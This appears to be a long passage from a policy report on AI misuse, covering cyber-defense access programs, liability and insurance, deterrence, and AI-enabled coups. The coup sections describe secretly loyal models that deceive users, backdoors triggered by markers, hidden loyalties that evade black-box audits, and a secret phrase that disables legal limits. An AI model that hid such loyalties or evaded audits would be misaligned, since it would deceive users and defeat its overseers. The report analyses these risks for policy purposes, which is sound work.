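Some maintainers, who are often volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't write patches fast enough. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably covers only flaws already patched, and 86 percent of those reported were still waiting for a patch. Anthropic expected many more patches within the usual 90 days, and said it was probably missing some that maintainers hadn't announced.

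In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. He also denied that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. AISI's results support Anthropic's claim that Mythos is better than earlier models at carrying out attacks, but that is a different skill from finding flaws. Anthropic had a reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, but doing so left outsiders unable to check its claims.

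Companies that fix their own code can patch flaws faster because they don't have to persuade a volunteer to accept each repair. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. Giving defenders a stronger model through differential access therefore brings less benefit without funding for people to check and install the fixes it produces.

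OpenAI's program, Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some models for defensive work such as analyzing malware and reviewing code. Daybreak Red adds specialized hacking models for testing systems with their owners' permission. By September 2026, OpenAI had approved 2,000 organizations and workspaces, including security companies, defense organizations and police forces, according to its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). Approved companies don't always get the strongest model. In November, OpenAI's rules kept the ordinary safeguards on Astra for Blue users and reduced them only for organizations with Red access, which individuals can't apply for.

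### Hospitals, schools and small firms

The first Glasswing partners were mostly large technology companies. Anthropic added about 150 organizations in June, partly because power, water and healthcare had been poorly represented. But Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, and even if the number is only 200,000, the two groups together covered about one in a thousand.

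Access has since become much easier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, expanded in October, lets security teams, infrastructure operators and individual researchers apply for the lowest of three tiers, and they should hear back in about two days. That tier includes the newest Mythos models with reduced safeguards. The higher tiers, for testing systems by attacking them, are open only to organizations and require stronger proof.

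In September, OpenAI promised $1 billion in support for water systems, grid operators, local governments, community banks and others with few security staff. The support consists of credits, access and training rather than cash, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks*. OpenAI also began a trial with MS-ISAC, which shares warnings about cyberattacks among thousands of public bodies, including public hospitals and schools. But the first participants are government and water system staff, so most hospitals and schools must wait for the trial to expand.

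Even when these organizations are eligible, their main obstacle remains. They have long lacked the money, staff and time for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). A small hospital writes little of its own software, so a model that finds flaws in code is of limited use to it. It needs its suppliers to send patches and someone to install them on machines that doctors are using. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that cost, distribution and a lack of organizational capacity can delay fixes that already exist.

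Suppliers can do part of this work. In August Anthropic started helping security companies build Mythos 5 into the products that protect hospitals and utilities. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that customers receive patches or alerts but never give the model instructions. This reduces the risk of misuse without requiring every hospital to be vetted, but an error or break-in at one supplier could affect many hospitals at once.

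Models can also find mistakes in how an organization has set up its computers. Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to examine a test copy of their research platform and found a cloud setting that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. AISI has experts who can tell a real weakness from a false alarm, but school districts often don't.

### Whether hacking alone could cause a catastrophe

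Anthropic estimates that a major attack on most of the organizations it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. "Affect" could mean that people have to change a password or that they lose electricity in winter. OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra can develop working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. OpenAI later rated Astra "Critical" for hacking.

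Other researchers expect serious but manageable harm. Lambert thought an early leak of Mythos would have accelerated existing problems without creating new kinds, and Narayanan and Kapoor point to earlier automated tools that helped defenders more than attackers. Organizations can restore computers from backups, and engineers can run some equipment by hand. Most criminals also want to be paid, so they have little reason to destroy the systems their victims need to pay them.

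The main question is whether a cyberattack could cut off something people need to live, in many places at once and for a long time. Months without electricity would kill many people, though a day without it kills few. The best argument that such an attack is possible is that thousands of utilities may depend on the same software, so one flaw could disable them together, and a state at war might want to do this. The best argument against it is that utilities differ in their equipment and local settings, and an attacker would have to keep them all from recovering. AISI's tests don't settle the question because its simulated networks have no defenders or repair crews.

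How a funder should divide its money depends heavily on how likely a cyber catastrophe is. Suppose a funder puts the chance of a biological catastrophe at 2 percent over the next decade, expects a cyber catastrophe to be equally deadly, and divides its money between the two in proportion to the risks. Cyber defense would get about 5 percent of the budget if the chance of a cyber catastrophe is 0.1 percent, and a third if it is 1 percent.

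Ordinary cybercrime shouldn't enter this calculation, though it is a good reason for governments to spend on cyber defense from other budgets. If AI raised the cost of cybercrime by a tenth, the extra harm would be about $50 billion a year by Anthropic's figure, spread over many victims. But cyber defense also protects model weights, which thieves could run without the filters that keep people from getting help with biological weapons. That justifies spending a larger share on securing AI companies than the direct risk from hacking would.

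Banks and large software companies already have commercial reasons to protect themselves, so a funder can achieve more by supporting open-source maintainers, water utilities and hospitals. Maintainers need people to check vulnerability reports and write patches. Utilities and hospitals need staff to install patches and money to replace equipment too old to update. Replacing that equipment would help even after attackers have models as good as the defenders'.

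## Using liability and deterrence against misuse

When a hacker uses an AI model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the harm. Courts and governments can punish the hacker, the company whose model was used, or a state that sponsored the attack, or make them compensate the victims. People who expect this may take more care or abandon the attack. But a hacker fears prison, a company fears lawsuits and a government fears retaliation, so a threat that deters one may not deter the others.

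### When a developer is liable for a user's crime

In most American injury cases, the victim has to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused the harm. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) notes that the risk of liability gives people a reason to be careful and that immunity removes that reason. For an AI company, negligence might mean releasing a model without testing whether it helps novices make weapons, or ignoring a user who asks for ransomware every day.

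Under strict liability, people must compensate those they harm even if they took reasonable precautions. *Your AI Breaks It?*, by Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, gives the examples of a neighbor's pet tiger and rubble from someone's dynamite. Strict liability applies to keeping tigers and blasting because these activities are uncommon and dangerous however carefully people do them. Weil would treat the development of frontier AI in much the same way.

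Misuse makes it harder to hold a company liable because someone else did the harm. A judge can treat the user's crime as a superseding cause, an independent act that breaks the legal link between the company's conduct and the injury. In 1995 Timothy McVeigh killed 168 people in Oklahoma City with a truck bomb made partly from ammonium nitrate fertilizer. Victims sued companies that they said had made the ammonium nitrate, but in 1998 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case, treating the bombers' crime as a superseding cause.

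Someone else's crime usually doesn't break the chain of causation if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A landlord who leaves the locks broken after several robberies can be liable for the next one. An AI company that has published tests of its model's ability to help with pathogens would struggle to claim that it couldn't foresee someone trying to use the model that way. A company that never tested could claim this more easily, unless the court considered the lack of testing itself negligent.

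California's Assembly Bill 316 prevents developers from defending against a lawsuit by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025). In a misuse case, the developer would blame the human user instead.

Victims also have to show that the model probably made the difference. If all they have is average success rates, the calculation is:

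chance that the model made the difference = 1 − (success rate without the model ÷ success rate with it)

In the invented figures used earlier to explain marginal risk, 0.1 percent of attackers succeeded with textbooks and 0.5 percent with a new model, so there is an 80 percent chance that a successful attacker would have failed without the new model. If a free model already gave attackers a 0.4 percent success rate, the chance falls to 20 percent, and the developer would probably win. The free model's developer could point to another free model, so the victims might lose against every company. In the Active Site trial, AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, which gives a 29 percent chance. A chat log in which the model corrects the attacker's mistakes would be far better evidence than any average, but an attacker who runs an open-weight model at home may leave no log.

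### What a company can't pay

Even a company that is certain to lose in court can't lose more than it has:

largest share of the harm that the company faces = value of the company ÷ size of the harm

A company worth $100 billion that could contribute to $1 trillion of harm can be made to pay for at most a tenth of it. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that somebody uses its model for such an attack, and a $2 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but reduce the company's own expected loss by only $0.5 billion. A company that considered only its legal exposure wouldn't buy it. If victims had a one in five chance of winning in court, the safeguard would reduce the company's expected loss by only $0.1 billion.

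The real share is probably even lower, because much of an AI company's value consists of expected future profits, which would vanish after a disaster. Executives also have reasons to prevent a pandemic that would exist without any liability law. A more valuable company has more to lose, but the damage from a bad enough pandemic would exceed any company's value.

### Weil's proposal

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation wouldn't be feasible. He therefore wants courts to charge companies for the catastrophic risk in advance, through punitive damages (payments beyond what the victim lost) in smaller cases. He notes in his summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that current law greatly limits punitive damages and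 requires proof of negligence. He would combine them with strict liability and compulsory insurance. By 2026 he proposed that the required insurance should increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

A hypothetical company worth $100 billion has a 0.1 percent chance of contributing to a $1 trillion attack. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the company can pay at most $100 billion, so its expected liability is $0.1 billion. If courts expect victims to win ten smaller cases against it, they can recover the missing $0.9 billion by adding $90 million of punitive damages to each. The company then has a reason to buy safeguards against the large attack before it happens.

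The punitive damages depend on an estimate of the catastrophic risk. If the jury accepts an expert's estimate of 0.01 percent, they fall to $9 million per case. The method also needs smaller cases in which courts can award these damages. There would be plenty in hacking, since a model that could help disable a power grid would probably help with many ordinary thefts first. Biological attacks are rare, and the first case to reach a court might come from the catastrophe itself.

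Another weakness Weil recognizes is that companies might eliminate the small incidents that lead to lawsuits without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A developer could train its filters to block ransomware and leave its biology filter unchanged. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way to prevent the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. If that was closer monitoring of accounts, a court could add damages for pandemic risk, because monitoring that stops a ransomware gang might also catch a bioterrorist. The court couldn't add them if the cheapest fix was a better ransomware filter, which would do nothing about pathogens.

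Cristian Trout, who studies insurance for AI, raises several objections in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Courts have never used punitive damages in this way, and doing so might violate the constitutional right to due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Smaller harms that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may also be hard to find. He doubts that companies would learn much from the awards about which precautions to take. A developer that paid $90 million after a ransomware case would have to work out that most of the sum was for an attack that had not happened.

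### Compulsory insurance

Insurance addresses the bankruptcy problem more directly, because the insurer can pay after the company runs out of money. An insurer also has a reason to find out how risky its customer is. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a system modeled on the one for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses, and they would have to carry insurance to cover that liability. Trout expects insurers to model the risks, monitor developers, advise them on preventing losses and lobby for stricter regulation.

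Trout would also make the developer's liability exclusive, so that victims couldn't sue anyone else for the same event. This makes insurance simpler, but it works poorly for misuse. A DNA company that shipped a pathogen's genes without checking the customer would have less reason to start screening if victims could sue only the AI developer.

Insurers set premiums from records of past losses, and no such records exist for AI-assisted pandemics. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) states that commercial insurers obviously can't cover existential risks. Trout proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort, as it does for terrorism and nuclear accidents, and charge developers a premium based on their risk. Officials would have to estimate the same tiny probabilities that make Weil's juries unreliable, and companies would lobby for low premiums. Still, a single agency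 could revise a poor estimate each year, unlike a jury, which decides only one case.

Many ordinary insurance policies may not cover AI at all. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) ask national governments to quickly approve or reject insurers' requests about exclusions for AI risks, and to require explicit coverage from the frontier AI companies they buy from.

Liability and insurance costs would fall hardest on American companies that publish model weights. The publisher can't monitor users or close an account, so an insurer would have to charge up front for any harm that anyone might do with the model. That price is arguably right, because publication can't be undone. But Moonshot AI and Zhipu are in China, where an American judgment is hard to collect, and a university group that published a model would have little to lose. If the cost drove American companies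 to stop publishing, attackers could switch to Chinese or university models.

Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on tort law. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see it mostly as a way to fill gaps until governments regulate frontier AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that liability directly addresses the central policy problem. His case is stronger for accidents than for misuse, because a company sued over misuse can blame the criminal and argue that the criminal could have used a rival model. If misuse were the only catastrophic risk, a government would do better to require specific precautions, such as testing and monitoring, and keep lawsuits as a backup.

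### What the state laws require

Four recent state laws deal with frontier developers or the people who audit them. None makes a developer compensate the victims of misuse.

| Law | Duties for developers | Audits | Maximum fine | Lawsuits by victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (2025) | Publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | Not required | $1 million per violation | Existing rights remain |
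| New York RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Not required | $1 million, then $3 million | No new right to sue |
| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Similar to SB 53 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No new right to sue, existing rights remain |
| California SB 813 (2026) | None | Voluntary | None | An audit counts as evidence |

Most duties in the first three laws fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a set amount of computing power, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Companies can be fined for breaking their own published frameworks, failing to report or making misleading statements, and only state attorneys general can collect the fines. A $1 million fine is 0.001 percent of the value of a $100 billion company. The size of the fine depends on how severe the violation is, but the maximum does not rise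 with the number of people killed.

The California and Illinois laws define catastrophic risk in almost identical words. To qualify, an incident must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The weapons clause clearly covers misuse. The cyberattack clause may cover little of it, because human criminals usually supervise their tools. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in 2025, people chose the targets and approved each break-in, so a developer could argue that they provided meaningful oversight.

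The definition excludes information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than another AI model of this kind, so a developer can't excuse dangerous answers by pointing to a rival's chatbot, as it might in court. But the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) both count theft of model weights as a reportable incident only if it leads to death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model, the company might have nothing to report. Both laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government from the definition.

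The Illinois audit could make the frameworks more meaningful. An independent auditor with access to unredacted documents will report whether the company substantially complied with the law, and the company can't make the auditor's payment depend on the result. Advocates had sought such a requirement in California and New York without success, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Deeper audits reveal more. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and say current practice reaches only the first. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth, which isn't yet feasible.

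Under the March 2025 version of California's SB 813, a developer could defeat a claim for injury or property damage by showing that a private body approved by the attorney general had certified its model, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the state's consumer attorneys opposed the bill. A later draft, described in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), instead presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but let the victim try to disprove it.

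Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026. Under the final text, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a developer's audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a law firm commentary on Mondaq, finds the phrase unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. This is a reasonable compromise for misuse, because if passing an audit were conclusive, it could protect a developer whose safeguards failed against a new jailbreak.

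These laws could still help victims indirectly. If a company promised in its published framework to monitor biology questions and then didn't, the victims' lawyers could use the framework as evidence of negligence. Companies may respond by writing vaguer promises, so auditors would need to criticize vague promises as well as broken ones.

### Deterring individual attackers

Serious attackers already face severe punishment. Making a biological weapon can bring a life sentence in the United States, so higher penalties would add little. The chance of being caught matters more. Suppose a hacker expects to make $50,000 from a ransom, faces a 1 percent chance of five years in prison, and would pay $100,000 to avoid each year there. The expected punishment is equivalent to losing $5,000, so he goes ahead. If police raised the chance of conviction to 12 percent, it would be equivalent to losing $60,000,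 and he would probably stop. Without a higher chance of conviction, the sentence would have to be 60 years to match that, and few people worry about the later years of a sentence as much as the first.

AI companies can make conviction more likely because their records connect requests to accounts, payments and devices. Deterrence is thus another reason for monitoring, provided that users know about it and that companies report serious cases. Deterrence stops working if the attacker runs an open-weight model or lives in a country that won't extradite him.

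Attribution can take years even with enormous effort. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the FBI needed nearly seven years to conclude that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army laboratory, was responsible, and he killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him. A National Research Council committee concluded in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't definitively establish where the anthrax came from. Someone planning a similar attack could reasonably expect to stay free for years and might never stand trial.

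A person who expects to die in the attack has no reason to fear prison. The threat of prison can still deter people he depends on, such as an accomplice, a supplier or a friend who lends him a laboratory, because they expect to live. Police can also arrest him before the attack if planning it or acquiring the materials is a crime and somebody notices the preparations. If he needs no help, screening and outbreak defenses are much more useful than punishment.

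### Deterring states

A state can respond to another state's attack with sanctions, cyberattacks or force, but only if it knows whom to punish. Investigators used to take a very skilled hacking operation as evidence that a government was behind it. If AI gives lone criminals similar skill, as Anthropic claims, skill becomes weaker evidence, and a government can more easily blame criminals for its own attacks. Governments that want to deter AI-assisted attacks therefore need better ways to identify attackers as well as credible threats.

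In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose case for nonproliferation Toner criticizes, propose a different kind of deterrence between major powers, meant to stop states from developing very powerful AI in the first place. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to an AI that would let it dominate the others, a rival could sabotage the project, for example with a cyberattack. Since each side knows this, neither should try to gain a monopoly. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist, not advocating attacks. They say states could manage this situation so that it discourages dangerous projects without escalating.

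*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence of this kind is better than a race, partly because it would slow both sides, but lists serious weaknesses. The threat of sabotage could lead to military escalation. Deterrence would probably slow AI progress but not stop it permanently. And if developers made their projects very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike, and that situation would be dangerously unstable.

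Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger. A missile launch is hard to mistake for anything else, while a training run for a decisive AI may look from outside like a run for a better chatbot. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, but acting on suspicion could start a conflict over a commercial product.

If misuse were the only catastrophic risk, states would have one less reason to accept such an arrangement, because they would not need to fear that they or a rival might lose control of an AI. They would still fear what a rival could do with an obedient AI, but each state would also be more confident that it could use such a system safely, and so more tempted to build one in secret.

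MAIM also conflicts with strong weight security, since a data center that keeps spies out will usually keep saboteurs out too. A hardware limit on how fast data can leave conflicts less, because it slows theft of the weights without protecting the building's power supply. A government that wanted to prevent theft but leave a rival some means of sabotage short of missiles could prioritize such limits.

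## Limiting misuse by people with authorized access

Deterrence and data center security work against outsiders but do little about a chief executive, general or president who is entitled to run the model and gives it a harmful order. This authorized misuse is the hardest case for the misuse-only model, because an AI that always obeys will obey these people too. They also don't have to defeat the safeguards, because a company's leaders decide what its models refuse, who passes its identity checks and who may see the weights, and a government can pressure those leaders.

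### How AI could help a few people seize power

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking, which did not exist when they wrote.

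Today a coup needs soldiers, and officials to keep the country running afterwards, and some of them refuse. Suppose a coup needs 20 officers to go along with it and each has an 80 percent chance of doing so. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 agree is about 1 percent. If obedient AI systems replace 15 of them, the chance rises to about 33 percent. Real officers watch each other, and coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed, so the risk of refusal is a weaker check than in this example.

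A head of state planning to seize power could get military robots that obey orders from the top without revealing the plan, because this is a reasonable thing for a commander-in-chief to ask for. In a crisis, the military might deploy the robots before anyone had decided what they should do if an order was illegal. That question is hard even without time pressure, since in a constitutional crisis the courts, the legislature and the president may each claim to have the law on their side.

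An AI could also serve someone in secret. If AI systems did most of an AI company's research, the chief executive could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to him or her. That model would then make its successors loyal too, and the army might eventually buy one. Such a model would deceive its users, but this still counts as misuse because a person ordered it. Forethought distinguishes this from a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave in a fixed way when a particular input appears. *AI Integrity* (2026) gives the example of a drone that works normally in tests but won't attack anything carrying an enemy's markers. In 2025 it would have been hard to plant a sophisticated loyalty in a leading model without colleagues noticing, but it would become easier if AI did the work.

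Leaders might also keep the strongest models to themselves. Companies already use new models for months before releasing them, and sometimes withhold dangerous abilities from the public for good reasons, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Many employees have access now because they do the research. If AI took over the research, access could shrink to a few executives, or to officials who demanded it on national security grounds. They could use the model to design weapons, hack into the army's robots, or work out how to win elections and weaken the courts.

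### What is history and what is conjecture

The historical evidence concerns coups without AI. Soldiers and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, though rarely in mature democracies. Some needed very few people, such as the 60 soldiers who overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and the ten who carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups succeed only if nobody stronger intervenes. Forethought also cites Gabon, where 150 soldiers overthrew the president, but French troops restored him within days.

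People have also refused orders, with mixed results. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the prosecutor who was investigating him, and the attorney general and his deputy left office rather than comply. The next official in line fired the prosecutor, but the refusals caused a public scandal.

All accounts of AI's role in a coup are conjecture. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could run millions or billions of AI workers, but only if AI needs no more computation than a human brain does for the same work. Davidson gives a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress, at recent rates, in the first four months after AI fully takes over AI research. In that case, a company four months ahead of its rivals would be too far ahead for them or for auditors to check its work. Without such an acceleration, a four-month lead would be much less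 dangerous. Secretly building a robot army in factories without workers is more speculative still, because AI would have to replace manual labor as well.

The least speculative claim is that software built only to obey won't refuse an order, as officials can. This applies to ordinary abuses as well as coups. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes AI agents at the tax authority that choose political opponents for audits and leave no record of a decision that anyone could challenge in court. An agency could do this with much weaker AI than a coup would require.

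### Whether refusals hinder a chief executive

Shlegeris has complained that work on misuse neglects the powerful. He argues that training a model to refuse users' requests doesn't help if the company's chief executive wants the harmful answer. In an online discussion of his argument, he agreed with a reader that the greatest danger is misuse by people with full authority, which no security measure can prevent, rather than theft of the weights.

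Another reader partly disagreed, arguing that an executive plotting a takeover would need a version of the model without refusals, and that the company can put checks around that version. If the everyday model were easy to jailbreak, the company would have to supervise everything the executive did with it, which would ruin its value for legitimate work. The same reader thought that neither refusals nor security against insiders would do much to prevent ordinary abuses of office.

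A third reader objected that security against insiders constrains only people who aren't officially in charge. This reader expected governments to take control of very advanced AI and thought that any remedy for government misuse would probably have to be political.

The partial defense of refusals seems right for a company whose leader doesn't control everything, because robust refusals leave fewer ways to get dangerous help and so fewer places to guard. Refusals are worth much less if the leader can waive the remaining check, and nearly all the proposed checks are vulnerable to this to some degree.

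### Checks inside companies and who can override them

One check is to require several people to approve any use of a model version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Companies keep such versions for research and testing. Forethought suggests that they could instead make one for a particular test and delete it afterwards. A chief executive can override an approval rule by dismissing the approvers or appointing loyal ones, unless at least one of them answers to an independent board or an outside body. Technical staff may be able to bypass the rule, because they routinely fine-tune models for research and fine-tuning can remove refusals. The rule therefore has to cover fine-tuning as well.

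A company can also divide the work of building a model among several teams and have more than one person review the code, so that nobody could plant a hidden loyalty alone. But an executive who replaced those teams with obedient AI systems would need no accomplices. Forethought therefore wants different human teams to keep control of different stages even after AI can do all the work.

Logs of what people ask the model to do would give a board or a prosecutor evidence against a leader, if the leader can't edit them. The simplest way to ensure this is to send copies to an outside body as the system writes them. The leader could still order the logging to stop, but the outside body would notice the gap. A government could also classify the copies. Executives also have reason to dislike logs because a court can demand them in an unrelated lawsuit. Logs are little use in a military system if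 a single order is enough to cause a catastrophe.

A company can compute a digital fingerprint of a model's weights right after training and store it in several places. If someone alters the weights later, the fingerprint no longer matches. This check doesn't detect a loyalty that someone added during training.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that outside auditors who can only question a model seldom find a hidden loyalty, while checks on its training data work much better. A company can therefore allow an audit but defeat it by withholding the data and code. A law could require full access, but a government might exempt its own projects. Illinois will require yearly audits, but these check compliance with the law, not whether a company's models are loyal to someone. If one company were far ahead of the others, even auditors with full access might lack the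 skill to use it.

Companies can also publish rules for how their models should behave, so that outsiders can check whether the models follow them. Forethought wants these rules to forbid helping anyone evade the company's security or plant a hidden loyalty in a model. However, the company can change the rules, or use different ones for its internal models and those it sells to the army. For these models, Forethought proposes that several independent parties see the full rules and the public see a redacted version.

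Contracts might last longer than company policies, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. But it can pressure a reluctant supplier, as the US government did with Anthropic, or buy from a competitor with looser terms.

Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove many of these checks. It still expects them to help, because some leaders would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity arose, and removing a check would alert other people who stand to lose from a coup. Checks that take up little of researchers' time are also harder to abolish, because a leader can't claim that they slow down the work.

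### AI that refuses illegal orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents should refuse to break the law. A law-following AI is loyal to the person it works for but won't violate a broad set of laws for them, including core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The opposite is an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its boss more harm than good.

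O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. In the United States, the prisoner could sue the warden for violating his constitutional rights. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner couldn't sue the agent, because it isn't a legal person. The medical staff wouldn't be liable either, because the agent had deceived them, and the state might be immune from lawsuits. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties on AI agents directly, without necessarily giving them rights. They would also bar AI agents from certain government jobs until tests showed that the agents rigorously follow the law.

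Congress could enforce this by making it a condition of agencies' funding for AI agents. O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure what to require of private companies before they put an agent into use, and O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan note that police and lawsuits already provide some protection in the private sector. Lawsuits deter officials much less, because officials often have legal immunity.

If AI reliably did what people intended, training it to follow the law would be fairly easy. The harder question is who could change the instruction:

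- A developer could build in a secret phrase that switches off the legal limits.
- Congress could drop the funding condition, and a leader who controlled the legislature could change the laws that the AI follows.
- A president could claim the authority to interpret the law for the whole executive branch. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments against this, but worry about the current Supreme Court's sympathy for broad claims of presidential power.

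A leader might also get around the law without changing it. Forethought warns that someone with a strong AI adviser could search for a legal argument that would persuade the army's AI systems, including a loophole that human officers would not take seriously. Some steps toward a coup, possibly including planting a hidden loyalty in an AI system, may not be illegal.

The proposal still has some value despite these gaps. Human soldiers have often taken part in coups, so they were never a very reliable check on illegal orders, and an AI that refused clearly illegal orders might do better than some of them. The alternative is to keep AI out of coercive government work. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on this, but point out that citizens would lose the benefits of more efficient government and that rival states might use AI for such work anyway. The case for a ban is strongest for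 jobs such as commanding armed robots, where a single mistake about the law could cause irreversible harm.

### The conflict between restricting access and dispersing power

Restricting a dangerous model to a few trusted people makes it harder for terrorists to get, because fewer users could leak it through carelessness or disloyalty. It also increases the trusted group's advantage over everyone else, which wider sharing would reduce.

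Suppose, for illustration, that each outside group with access has a 30 percent chance of noticing and stopping an attempt to use the model to seize power, and a 1 percent chance of letting terrorists get hold of the model.

| Outside groups with access | Chance that at least one stops the takeover | Chance that terrorists get the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1% |
| 5 | 83% | 5% |
| 10 | 97% | 10% |
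| 100 | Almost 100% | 63% |

In this example, ten groups provide nearly all the protection against a takeover, and the next 90 mostly add to the risk of leaks. But the calculation assumes that the groups act independently. Ten agencies that answer to the same president might all stay silent, so their combined chance of stopping the president could be close to that of a single group. Five groups that included a court, the opposition party and an allied government would probably protect better than 50 federal contractors.

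How many people should have access also depends on the capability. Forethought would have several government bodies oversee military models without sharing them widely. It would give hacking models first to people who secure critical systems, but exclude those best placed to plant hidden loyalties, such as AI company executives. It wants auditors and a company's own employees to have access to models that do AI research. It would usually share models that give strategic advice with the public, because the main danger is that one group has a monopoly on them.

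Tight limits on virology models would do little to help an aspiring dictator, because a pathogen could kill millions of people but is a poor tool for governing a country. Hacking is a harder case, because the same skill could help a terrorist shut down a power grid or a president take control of the army's robots. Giving defenders a short head start still makes sense, provided that they are a varied group and the government can't choose all of them.

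A single national AI project would make the conflict worse. It could improve security against foreign spies and slow a dangerous race, but no rival could check its models, and the whole army might depend on one supplier. Forethought advises against such a project unless it is needed to reduce other risks, and would want legislative committees, courts and ideally allied nations to oversee it.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a path to totalitarian rule in which control expands gradually in response to other AI risks. If misuse were the only catastrophic risk, the most likely justification would be fear of terrorism. Officials who wanted to monitor every scientist's AI use or license every strong model could point to a real danger each time, and no single step would look like a seizure of power. Expiry dates on restrictions would help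 too, especially if officials who wanted to renew a restriction had to show how many attacks it is likely to prevent.

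## How governments have acted on a misuse-centered view

No major government has fully acted on the misuse-only model, which would mean writing rules about weapons, hackers and spies but none about AI systems that escape control. The United States came closest in 2025, when its officials stopped naming loss of control among their priorities for testing models. By the end of 2026, most new American proposals included loss of control again.

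The table compares the documents' provisions because speeches and official names are a poor guide to policy. Two entries are American bills that Congress hasn't passed. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) ranks the SAFE AI Act, a later draft, above its rivals.

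| Document | On misuse | On loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | Reports on weapons and hacking tests and on weight security, DNA screening, identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Reports on tests for self-replication |
| Bletchley Declaration (November 2023) | Shared research and national policies | The same |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Risk limits that each company sets, protection of weights | The same limits, if the company chooses to cover it |
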